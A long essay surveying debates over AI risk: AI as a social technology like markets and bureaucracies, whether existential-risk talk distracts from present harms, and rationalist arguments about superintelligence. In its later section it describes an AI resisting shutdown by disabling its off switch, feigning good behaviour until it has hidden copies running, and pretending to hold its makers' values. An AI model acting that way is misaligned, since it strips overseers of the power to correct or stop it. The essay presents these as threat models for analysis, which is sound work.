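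One of his examples is the airline passenger who cannot board a full flight. To fill in some details, suppose the airline sells 104 tickets for 100 seats because about five people usually don't show up. One morning 102 people arrive. The software picks the two who paid least, and the woman at the gate has to tell them. She cannot change the decision. The analyst who chose 104 worked from the average of past flights and has never heard of these passengers.

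*Accountability sinks*, a post on the blog A Working Library, quotes a general rule from Davies's book that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this rule, the woman at the gate is not accountable. Some executive could tell the analyst to sell 101 tickets, so that executive is accountable for the policy, even though nobody chose these two passengers. An airline's accountability sink therefore hides the responsible person without removing all responsibility. Firms may want to hide who is responsible, as Chiang suggested when he compared AI to consultants who take the blame for unpopular decisions.

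A market is different because nobody sets the price of tin, so the pot mender could appeal to every office in the trade without finding anyone able to lower it. A legislature could still change the rules of trade, but that takes many people acting together.

In an interview for New Books Network's *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, Davies explains that such systems have "consistent patterns of response to stimuli" but are not conscious and so have no incentives. He builds on the management theorist Stafford Beer, who argued in the 1950s, around when Wiener made similar remarks, that an organisation is an artificial intelligence whose decisions can differ from what its members intend.

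### Language models as a new social technology

Farrell, Shalizi, Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans argue in the Science paper that language models belong with markets and bureaucracies. In their view, people should think of the models as a new way to use information that others have gathered, rather than as agents or early versions of agents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

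The argument rests on what a language model computes. During training, developers adjust the model until it assigns high probability to the text that people have actually written. It breaks the probability of a passage down word by word (strictly, into pieces of words):

P(passage) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 given word 1) × P(word 3 given words 1 and 2) × …

A language model takes the user's prompt as the first words and draws the rest from whatever is likely to follow. Shalizi concludes that these models have no beliefs or desires, and not even the sort of goal that a thermostat has. If a user tells a model to be an agent, it produces text likely to follow a description of an agent, which he thinks is different from being one. He thinks worrying about language models growing out of control is as sensible as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

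Farrell and colleagues are more careful in the Science paper, where they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day form its own picture of the world and set its own goals, since human brains do. But they deny that language models are such systems and predict that more data and computing power will not turn them into agents.

This prediction goes further than the formula can support. The formula describes what a model computes, but a description of the parts does not settle how the whole behaves, as the example of the brain shows. Developers also train models further by rewarding answers that score well, and that training is an optimiser. In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi accept that optimisers adjust a model during training, but they say this does not make the model an optimiser. That is correct, but an optimiser can still produce things with goals, as evolution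 did with animals. Finding out whether training does something similar requires observation, and companies already sell language models as agents that carry out long tasks.

The essay is more convincing about what happens when an office starts to use these models. Models do well on average because they handle common cases best, but they are weakest on rare or new ones. A good clerk who meets the fruit picker learns something about the rule and may pass it on, whereas a program may confidently apply the boundary it already has. Officials will also try to influence the new systems as they did the old ones. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials responded by manipulating the growth figures. If the leaders turn to summaries by a language model, Farrell and Shalizi expect the officials to shape the documents it summarises.

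They also object to the idea that a sufficiently capable AI could replace officials altogether. During the Depression, the Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency, had to stimulate the economy and give the unemployed immediate help. These aims often conflicted, and no calculation could determine how much of one was worth giving up for the other, so the agency had to make a political choice. Better software would have carried out that choice more efficiently but could not have determined which choice was right.

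Farrell and Shalizi think that careless talk about superintelligence has already done damage. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. This is one conversation with an anonymous source, and Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that the cuts had many causes.

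They tentatively expect a bureaucracy that relies on language models to be harder to control than its supporters hope and its critics fear. Like the farmers in Chicago, people it harms may struggle to say what is happening to them, because nobody can easily describe what the model has left out.

### Governing systems that people cannot do without

None of these writers wants to get rid of markets or bureaucracies. Farrell says that modern life would be impossible without them, and Shalizi has written that people have no choice but to live among such powers and "to try to direct them to human ends". A commenter quoted that line under *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a *Language Log* post about the Economist article.

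The Science paper lists some of the institutions that people built for this purpose. Print got editors, peer review and libel law, banks got deposit insurance, stock markets got the Securities and Exchange Commission, and elections got election law. These worked to varying degrees and needed constant revision. Farrell and colleagues stress that people inside and outside each system had to fight for them over a long time, and expect the same to be true of AI. They think that without such efforts, power will move towards those who can make full use of the models and away from the people who supply the data or have the models used on them.

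On this account people have lost only part of their control over such systems, and they have sometimes won some of it back.

### If intentions are not needed for harm

Farrell says that readers who understand this can stop worrying about the Singularity. He writes that machine-learning systems will not rise up in anger and overturn people "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have.

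The words in brackets undermine the reassurance. By Farrell's own account, the older systems swept away much of earlier social life and left people at the mercy of things they cannot understand, all without anger or intentions. So if language models also lack intentions, that alone is no reason to think they are safe.

Shalizi's trouble with the word "drive" supports the same point. He needed a word for systems that keep expanding without wanting anything, and someone who fears superintelligence can use that word too. Musk's strawberry-picking AI would do the same damage with no inner life, as long as it kept choosing whatever produced more strawberries.

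A language model can also be part of an optimiser without being one itself. Suppose a lender has a model write a thousand versions of a letter to people who are behind on their loans. The lender keeps the ten letters that bring in the most money, has the model write a thousand variations on those, and repeats this every week. After a year the letters may be extremely good at frightening people, even though the model has only been continuing text and the staff have only been looking at repayments.

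Farrell and his co-authors can fairly reply that they never called language models harmless. The Science paper says that seeing them as cultural technologies increases their potential impact. They reject the idea that the danger is a machine rebellion, and they think the history of markets and bureaucracies is a better guide. Humanity has survived that history, which includes enormous harms and benefits.

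But markets and bureaucracies need people. One reader of the Language Log post objected that they would cease to exist if humanity did, whereas the AI that people fear would carry on. Another replied that the comparison does not overlook this idea but rejects it as nonsense. Shalizi had drawn a similar distinction in *On Shoggothim* (2023), noting that language models take in the products of human intelligence, while the older systems "actually run on human beings". This dependence limits the harm the older systems can do, because a market that ruins all its customers has nobody left to buy, and a bureaucracy stops if its clerks stay at home.

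The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, largely shares Farrell and Shalizi's view of institutions but adds that the new shoggoths are fast and potentially autonomous. The Science paper gives a reason to doubt their autonomy, since language models still depend on writers, programmers, users and tens of thousands of people who rate their answers. But many of those people are paid, so the companies that employ them have a reason to automate their work too.

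## The case for putting present harms first, and the evidence on distraction

The workers who rate and filter chatbots' answers also come up in the argument over priorities. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Musk. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who replied three days later through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

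They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media, but complained that it addressed none of the harm already happening. They listed companies that exploit workers and take other people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of these systems. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

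This reply and later writing in the same spirit give four reasons for moving attention to present harms. First, the harms are documented. Second, they have identifiable victims and companies that can be held responsible. Third, talk of doom flatters AI companies and may help them shape the rules. Fourth, governments that cannot manage today's AI are unlikely to manage anything more powerful. Each reason could be true without the others. None of them shows that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms, which needs separate evidence.

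### Harms that already have victims

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna open their book *The AI Con* (2025) with a forum on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held in late 2023. Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such numbers are based on fantasy, and they discuss Detroit instead.

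In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Software had searched 49 million photos and matched his driving licence to a frame of video from a theft. The detectives did not admit the mistake until he held the frame next to his face. Three years later, another false match led police to arrest Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although the car thief in the video was not visibly pregnant. She started having contractions during her eleven hours in custody. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most of the people facial recognition is known to have misidentified.

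Anyone can check these cases in a way that isn't possible for a p(doom) of 10%. A legislator can learn from good records that a harm is real and roughly how common it is. If she also knows the victim and the firm, she can tell who should pay whom. A study might show that a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than men without identifying any woman who would have got the job, leaving a documented harm with no plaintiff. Williams's case has both documents and a plaintiff.

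Named victims also have a moral claim that doesn't depend on how many people could be helped elsewhere. A city that arrests the wrong man owes him an apology and compensation, even if the same money would save more lives in a flood barrier. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument for present harms, but it applies most clearly to the city and the software company, which wronged him. It applies less clearly to a young researcher who had no part in the arrest and is deciding what to work on.

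The DAIR authors add that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts accountability onto the machine, when it lies with the people who build the system. The arrest in Detroit shows how this can happen without any talk of superintelligence. A detective can say that the computer found a match, which Davies would call an accountability sink.

Prioritizing documented harm has a drawback, because harm is documented late. In 1984 nobody outside DuPont could have named a victim of PFOA, so a rule of attending only to proven harm would have given DuPont's factory very low priority. Lazar, in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, defends some speculation for a similar reason, but he would limit it to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI now.

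### If AI is a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and through choices people and organisations made. Someone has to turn a new AI method into a product, customers have to learn to use it, and firms have to rearrange their work around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

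Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI follows this course, most of the danger comes from people who use it for their own ends. The harms they list include discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press. They say their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism", which is close to Chiang's later view. They doubt that any of these harms will end humanity, but they think the harms could be extremely serious.

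"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that are disastrous for people, as speculative, meaning that its true probability might be zero and more research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different because no measurement made today can settle what governments will do in ten years.

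The asteroid fits the definition of "speculative", but it is an odd argument for a low priority, because astronomers responded to a 2% chance of impact by measuring again. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that nobody can separate out "speculative" risks and then give them lower priority. In practice, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for less than the word "speculative" suggests. They want more research on the questions that matter if AI is a normal technology, such as how criminals actually use it. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad people were studying them.

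Fast progress in the laboratory does not by itself refute the thesis that AI is a normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, explains that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so the argument should hold even if AI systems start to improve themselves. This makes the thesis hard to test by looking at what new models can do, but it does include two concrete predictions: that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a rebuttal from 2026, claims that these predictions have failed or soon will.

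Kapoor and Narayanan made their most important concession in May 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) had accepted their view of jobs but not their view of safety. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they agreed that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption may protect an office worker's job for years, but it does not protect a hospital from someone who uses AI to break into its computers this week. For dangers of that kind, they rely instead on an argument about how well society can prepare.

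### Who gains from talk of doom

In 2017, Chiang rejected the idea that technology companies were spreading fear of AI to distract people. That suspicion returned in a stronger form after the heads of several AI companies signed a public statement in May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Part of the argument is financial: warning that a machine could end the world also advertises it, because such a machine would have to be extraordinarily powerful. According to Scroll.in's review of *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna think that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI apocalypse share a faith in what the technology can do, and that while these two groups dominate the debate, the companies keep control of the technology's future.

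The other part concerns regulation. ITWeb's 2026 opinion piece *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* warns that companies can influence oversight without drafting any rules, by shaping which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. Some rules would also favour large companies. If a licence for powerful AI cost $20 million a year in tests and paperwork, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on the licence, while a rival with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The larger company might support the licence for safety reasons and still be pleased if it drove the rival out of the market. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that limiting who may build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence but also concentrates the market, which makes matters worse if the real danger is powerful companies.

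Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt most of this. They think ChatGPT explains both the alarm and the rise in generative AI investment, which grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. A firm that exaggerates the danger also takes a risk, because frightened legislators may regulate it now. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that the DAIR authors attacked, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

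These objections are reasonable, but they show only that the flattery theory lacks evidence, not that it is false. The theory can explain why a large company might welcome a licence. But a company gains no customers from a ban on its next product, so the theory does much less to explain the demand in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, where a member of Congress wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

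### Governments that cannot manage today's AI

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the easy policies, those that people with opposite views of AI can all support, will be very hard to carry out. If governments cannot manage those, they say, there is little hope for the far more radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want.

Both camps wanted companies to be open about their systems, outside auditors to examine those systems, and the law to protect researchers who test them for safety. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had still seen no concrete federal action in the United States on these measures.

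They propose to build resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm. Governments could help schools, hospitals and power grids find security flaws in their computer systems before attackers do. They could also have suppliers screen orders for synthetic biological material more carefully, which would help against terrorists whether or not they use AI. The alternative is nonproliferation, or trying to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation depended on enriched uranium being hard to get, and it still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that capabilities only the leading companies have today will be widely available within months.

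But the same essay complicates the argument from weak institutions. Resilience needs legislators, agencies and local bodies to cooperate for years, which the American government is bad at, while a president can restrict AI companies by decree. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is why drastic measures look attractive. So a government that fails at the easy policies may well try the radical ones sooner, but it is likely to fail at making them work for long.

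The argument does support practising on today's AI. Inspectors who have learned to audit a hiring program would be some use in auditing a more dangerous system. But cleaning training data to remove bias, a measure Swoboda and colleagues mention, would be useless against existential risk on some accounts of that risk.

### What would count as distraction

All this could justify more work on present harms even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The distraction claim adds that the two compete. Swoboda and colleagues set it out as an argument with two premises. Discussion of existential risk, on this account, has four effects:

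- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate public debate while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it allows companies to turn the conversation towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.

The other premise is that these effects distract from today's harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise and say that the second does not follow automatically, because the amount of attention people give is not always fixed. A person who reads about one danger from AI may become more alert to the others. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, but grant that some distraction could occur.

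Whether talk of extinction distracts a newspaper from AI's present harms depends on how many stories it would have run on those harms without such talk. Neither the number of stories on present harms nor their share of AI coverage measures this. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in one year, with 40 on present harms and 5 on extinction, and 300 the next year, with 90 on present harms and 60 on extinction. Stories on present harms have more than doubled, which might suggest no distraction, but their share has fallen from 40% to 30%, which might suggest some. If nobody had been talking about extinction, the paper might have run 130 stories on present harms in the second year, or only 60 if the talk of extinction drew in readers who then wanted to know about facial recognition.

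An experiment can supply the missing comparison, at least for individual readers.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with no repeat participants. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

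Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used real headlines but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

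Participants then judged whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the second study, Hoes and Gilardi also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have if it happened, because they suspected that their original question about capability mixed likelihood with impact.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the difference in those ratings between the people who read about extinction and the control group.

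| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It needs adjusting here because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 effects were zero, three or four would still appear significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance.

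Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction claim predicts, although only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. It was worth retesting because it is the largest change in the table and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study retested it and found no such fall. Calculating back from the unadjusted P-value of 0.45 gives a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That is compatible with a small distraction effect on this rating, but not with one as large as the second study suggested. The third study was also larger and asked each person to rate every statement, whereas the second used one statement of each kind.

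People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is a little strange, since extinction would presumably have more impact than a biased hiring program. This suggests that people were not using the scale to compare the size of the harms.

The study's design has limits that a larger sample would not remove. It measures what people think soon after reading five headlines, so it cannot show the effect of seeing such headlines every day for three years. The control group read nothing, so the small rises in concern could come from reading any alarming news about AI. The rating scale also lets someone give 9 out of 10 to both kinds of danger, whereas a foundation with one grant to award has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the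 risks and to support a petition, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. Finally, the participants were members of the public who were paid to answer surveys, and people who edit newspapers or draft laws may respond differently.

Hoes described the result more cautiously than the article's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats the study in much the same way, as evidence against distraction among individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

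Narayanan had once made the distraction argument. When the study appeared, he wrote publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which the experiments test, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for policies. He thought that events had not borne out the worry about coalitions either, but for this he had to rely on individual cases rather than experiments.

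### Press coverage

The main worry about the press is who gets to speak. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly questioned his authority or that of a colleague who put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter's only reply was "Wow". The article quotes Bender's objection to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. In her account, they believe people from the industry, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and ignore critics or introduce them as sceptics.

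This is good evidence about one news cycle and how deferential its coverage was, but it doesn't show that stories about wrongful arrests or lost jobs became rarer. They may have become more common, since editors who have just learned that readers care about AI will want more AI stories of every kind. Researchers could check by counting such stories in the weeks before and after Coxon's resignation and comparing them with coverage in a country where the resignation was hardly news.

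The evidence is cruder for 2023, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction brought AI existential risk into the news. Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis from the end of that year by someone who worked in AI governance and admitted being closer to the existential-risk side. It found that Google searches for Bender, Gebru and other critics, and for organisations that work on present harms, mostly held steady or rose after the wave of coverage. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

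The analysis also tried to separate the effects of interest in extinction from those of interest in AI generally. Most of the estimates were close to zero. When interest in extinction rose, searches about copyright were an estimated 0.3 standard deviations lower, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, were higher by the same amount. The method assumes that nothing else affected both searches about extinction and searches about present harms, which its author conceded was untrue. ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI, so searches for critics would be expected to rise whether or not talk of extinction drew some attention away from them.

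### Research money

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention. The Ford Foundation's support for her own organisation had just risen from about $114,000 a year ($570,000 over five years, given in 2021) to about $443,000 a year ($1.33 million over three years, given in August 2023). The foundation's support for DAIR also rose, from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI, without saying over how many years.

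These figures make it hard to believe that the alarm of 2023 caused donors to abandon present harms at once, but they don't establish much more. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of the decisions may have predated the alarm. The figures cover a few recipients and stop in 2023. They also leave out funding for existential risk, which could have grown much faster. And they can't show what the Ford Foundation would have given that year without the talk of extinction. It might have given less, if part of its aim was to support the other side of an argument that had become famous.

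Work on existential risk may also compete with work on present harms for researchers. A graduate student in computer science who writes her thesis on how an AI might deceive its makers can't also write it on wrongful arrests. But neither the grants nor the surveys can show whether she would otherwise have studied wrongful arrests or gone to work on advertising software.

### Legislators' time

*Big bang, low bar* notes that by late 2023 existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. The clearest sign that it was crowding out present harms came from the AI safety summit that the British government held that November. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international bodies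 and national governments were better placed to deal with other risks. That division of labour is sensible only if those bodies do their part.

Elsewhere, policymakers considered both present harms and catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI came out within days of the summit and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Narayanan cites it as a case of the two camps unintentionally helping each other. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite these decisions as evidence against the distraction claim. The decisions do show that a prominent bill about catastrophe need not stop bills about present harms, but not how many more of those California might have passed if the vetoed bill had not taken up so much of that year's debate.

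According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The committee also said nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

By the autumn of 2026, legislators' time was under more pressure than in any of those earlier cases. After a senior executive at Meta declared that superintelligence was arriving, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for reining in the leading AI companies and banning superintelligence, and said that this had to be the top priority in Congress. If her colleagues agreed, other business would have to wait, possibly including work on present harms from AI. Committee calendars, hearing transcripts and the fate of individual bills would be better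 evidence of whether they agreed than a single statement. Those records could also show whether the members who talk about extinction also sponsor bills on facial recognition.

Congress may be held back less by a lack of time than by having too many people who can block a decision. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this for the failure of measures on openness, auditing and protection for researchers. The measures had supporters in both camps, so neither camp had a reason to push them aside. A legislator who never thought about superintelligence would face the same obstacle.

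## Why superintelligence is held to be a different problem

Making superintelligence the top priority in Congress would make sense only if it could do harm that no company or government can. Rationalists think it could, arguing that a very capable machine might destroy people without ill will towards them, and that the constraints on companies would not restrain it. Many also agree with much of what critics such as Chiang say about institutions.

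### Harm without malice

Chiang thought a superintelligence would have the insight to see that nobody wants a planet covered in strawberries. Rationalists answer that it might understand this and still plant them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the idea behind this answer the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which does not include skill at choosing good ends.

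Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning how to get what he wants. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, a machine could lack the ability to grasp them and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

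The thesis concerns only what is possible, and Bostrom says it does not mean that anyone could easily give a machine a particular goal. The danger depends on which goals real machines end up with. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, current methods can produce an enormous variety of goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

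Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is less sure. A programmer who wrote out human values by hand might leave out something important, as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. But programs that learn from photographs almost never produce a face without a nose, and if an AI learns values from examples equally well, its mistakes may be small. She allows for one bad exception, in which training produces a system that only pretends to have the values its makers wanted. Nobody knows how closely an AI's values would need to match human values.

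An AI's exact goal matters less if most goals call for the same first steps. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it will probably achieve more if it keeps running and nobody changes its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it will do better with more resources and fewer rivals. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" here, as Shalizi did when he wrote about markets. Bostrom points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though most have good reasons to do it.

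Suppose a program's only goal is to win chess games. It wins 100 a day, and its owners plan to switch it off after a year, when it will have won 36,500. If it could disable the switch it would run for ten years and win 365,000. If it tried and failed, the owners would switch it off at once and it would win none. A program that chose whichever plan had the most expected wins would try when

q × 365,000 > 36,500

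where q is its chance of success. It would therefore try if q were above 10%. It needs no fear of death to reach this answer. The calculation resembles the one that Shapira and Zingales attribute to DuPont, and in both of them the people who would be hurt are missing.

Whether such a program is dangerous depends heavily on its odds of succeeding if it tries to take over. Grace would like some good romance in her life, and ruling the universe might help, but she finds the idea laughable because it would be so hard to do. She asks why an AI's odds should be so much better that taking over goes from absurd to obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could improve its odds before acting. They imagine it behaving well until it has copies running where nobody would look, such as in a solar-powered trailer in a desert.

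Grace also doubts that a useful AI has to make such calculations. She imagines a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to do so, so nothing would lead it to take its off switch into account. Buyers might prefer such a machine, because one that pursues its goal in unexpected ways is hard to trust.

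If an AI pursues its goal the way rationalists fear, indifference to people is enough to make it deadly. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". A chemical company can also kill people as a side effect, so rationalists still have to explain why the AI would be so much harder to stop.

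### What a thousand people can do together

The most detailed comparison is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, an AI alignment reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote a great deal. It starts by distinguishing kinds of work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than its best engineer could alone, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the landing gear.

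A game of Go does not divide up like this. In 2010, before computers could challenge the best players, a company the size of Microsoft would have lost a match to the world champion, because advice from a thousand weaker colleagues would not have improved its strongest player's game much. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move, and won.

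One game is weak evidence, and a voting crowd is not organised like a company. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, so the crowd must have played far better than its average member. The experiments collected in AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* mostly favour groups as well. In a 1938 study, groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study using a version of twenty questions, groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. These groups were much smaller than a corporation, but the results fit the idea that extra people help much more with some tasks than with others.

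A company can try to get around the problem by asking everyone for a plan and choosing the best one. Suppose the plans score 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10, so about one plan in 44 scores above 120. The table shows the average score of the best plan.

| People asked | Average score of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |
| 10,000 | 139 |

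Going from one person to ten adds 15 points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 7. Even these gains assume that everyone thinks independently and that the managers can recognise the best plan. However many people the company asks, it will only get plans that some person could think of.

In 2016, six years after Arbital's imaginary match, Google's DeepMind did beat one of the world's best Go players, Lee Sedol. Its program, AlphaGo, won four games out of five, and one of its winning moves looked like a mistake to the professionals watching. So, at least in Go, software can do better than any group of people at a task they cannot divide among themselves. The claim that the same will hold for running a business or a war is a prediction.

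According to Arbital, business strategy is more like Go than like designing an aircraft, and many companies act less cleverly than their cleverest employee would. A commenter on the AI Impacts page uses chess to illustrate a truly superior strategist. When a modern chess program makes a move that a grandmaster thinks is bad, the grandmaster should assume that he has missed something. No company deserves that much trust, since a company's share price often rises when it dismisses a chief executive whose mistakes outsiders had noticed for years.

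People can also usually understand what a company is doing once they have the facts. Shapira and Zingales, for example, analysed DuPont's choice with simple arithmetic. A superintelligence might use methods that nobody had thought of, as AlphaGo did in Go, so investigators could have all the documents and still not predict what it would do. But a company doesn't have to be brilliant to do harm, and DuPont only had to keep its neighbours uninformed.

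### In what sense a company is superintelligent

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people couldn't do in any amount of time, much as people can do work that other animals can't.

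A company comes closest to the collective form of superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site that answers newcomers' questions about AI risk, gives the example of a firm that can design every part of a smartphone. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. The site also offers the plausible guess that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded.

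Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies. In his book *Superintelligence*, he does not count any existing company even as a collective superintelligence, because he reserves that term for systems far more powerful than today's human groups. The term is therefore a poor guide to danger, since a company cannot vastly outperform the companies of its own time, however much power it has over individuals.

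Speed separates companies from computers more sharply. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days of thinking, and 20 of those days consist of steps that have to happen in order because each depends on the one before. If n people share the rest perfectly, the project takes

20 + 80 ÷ n days

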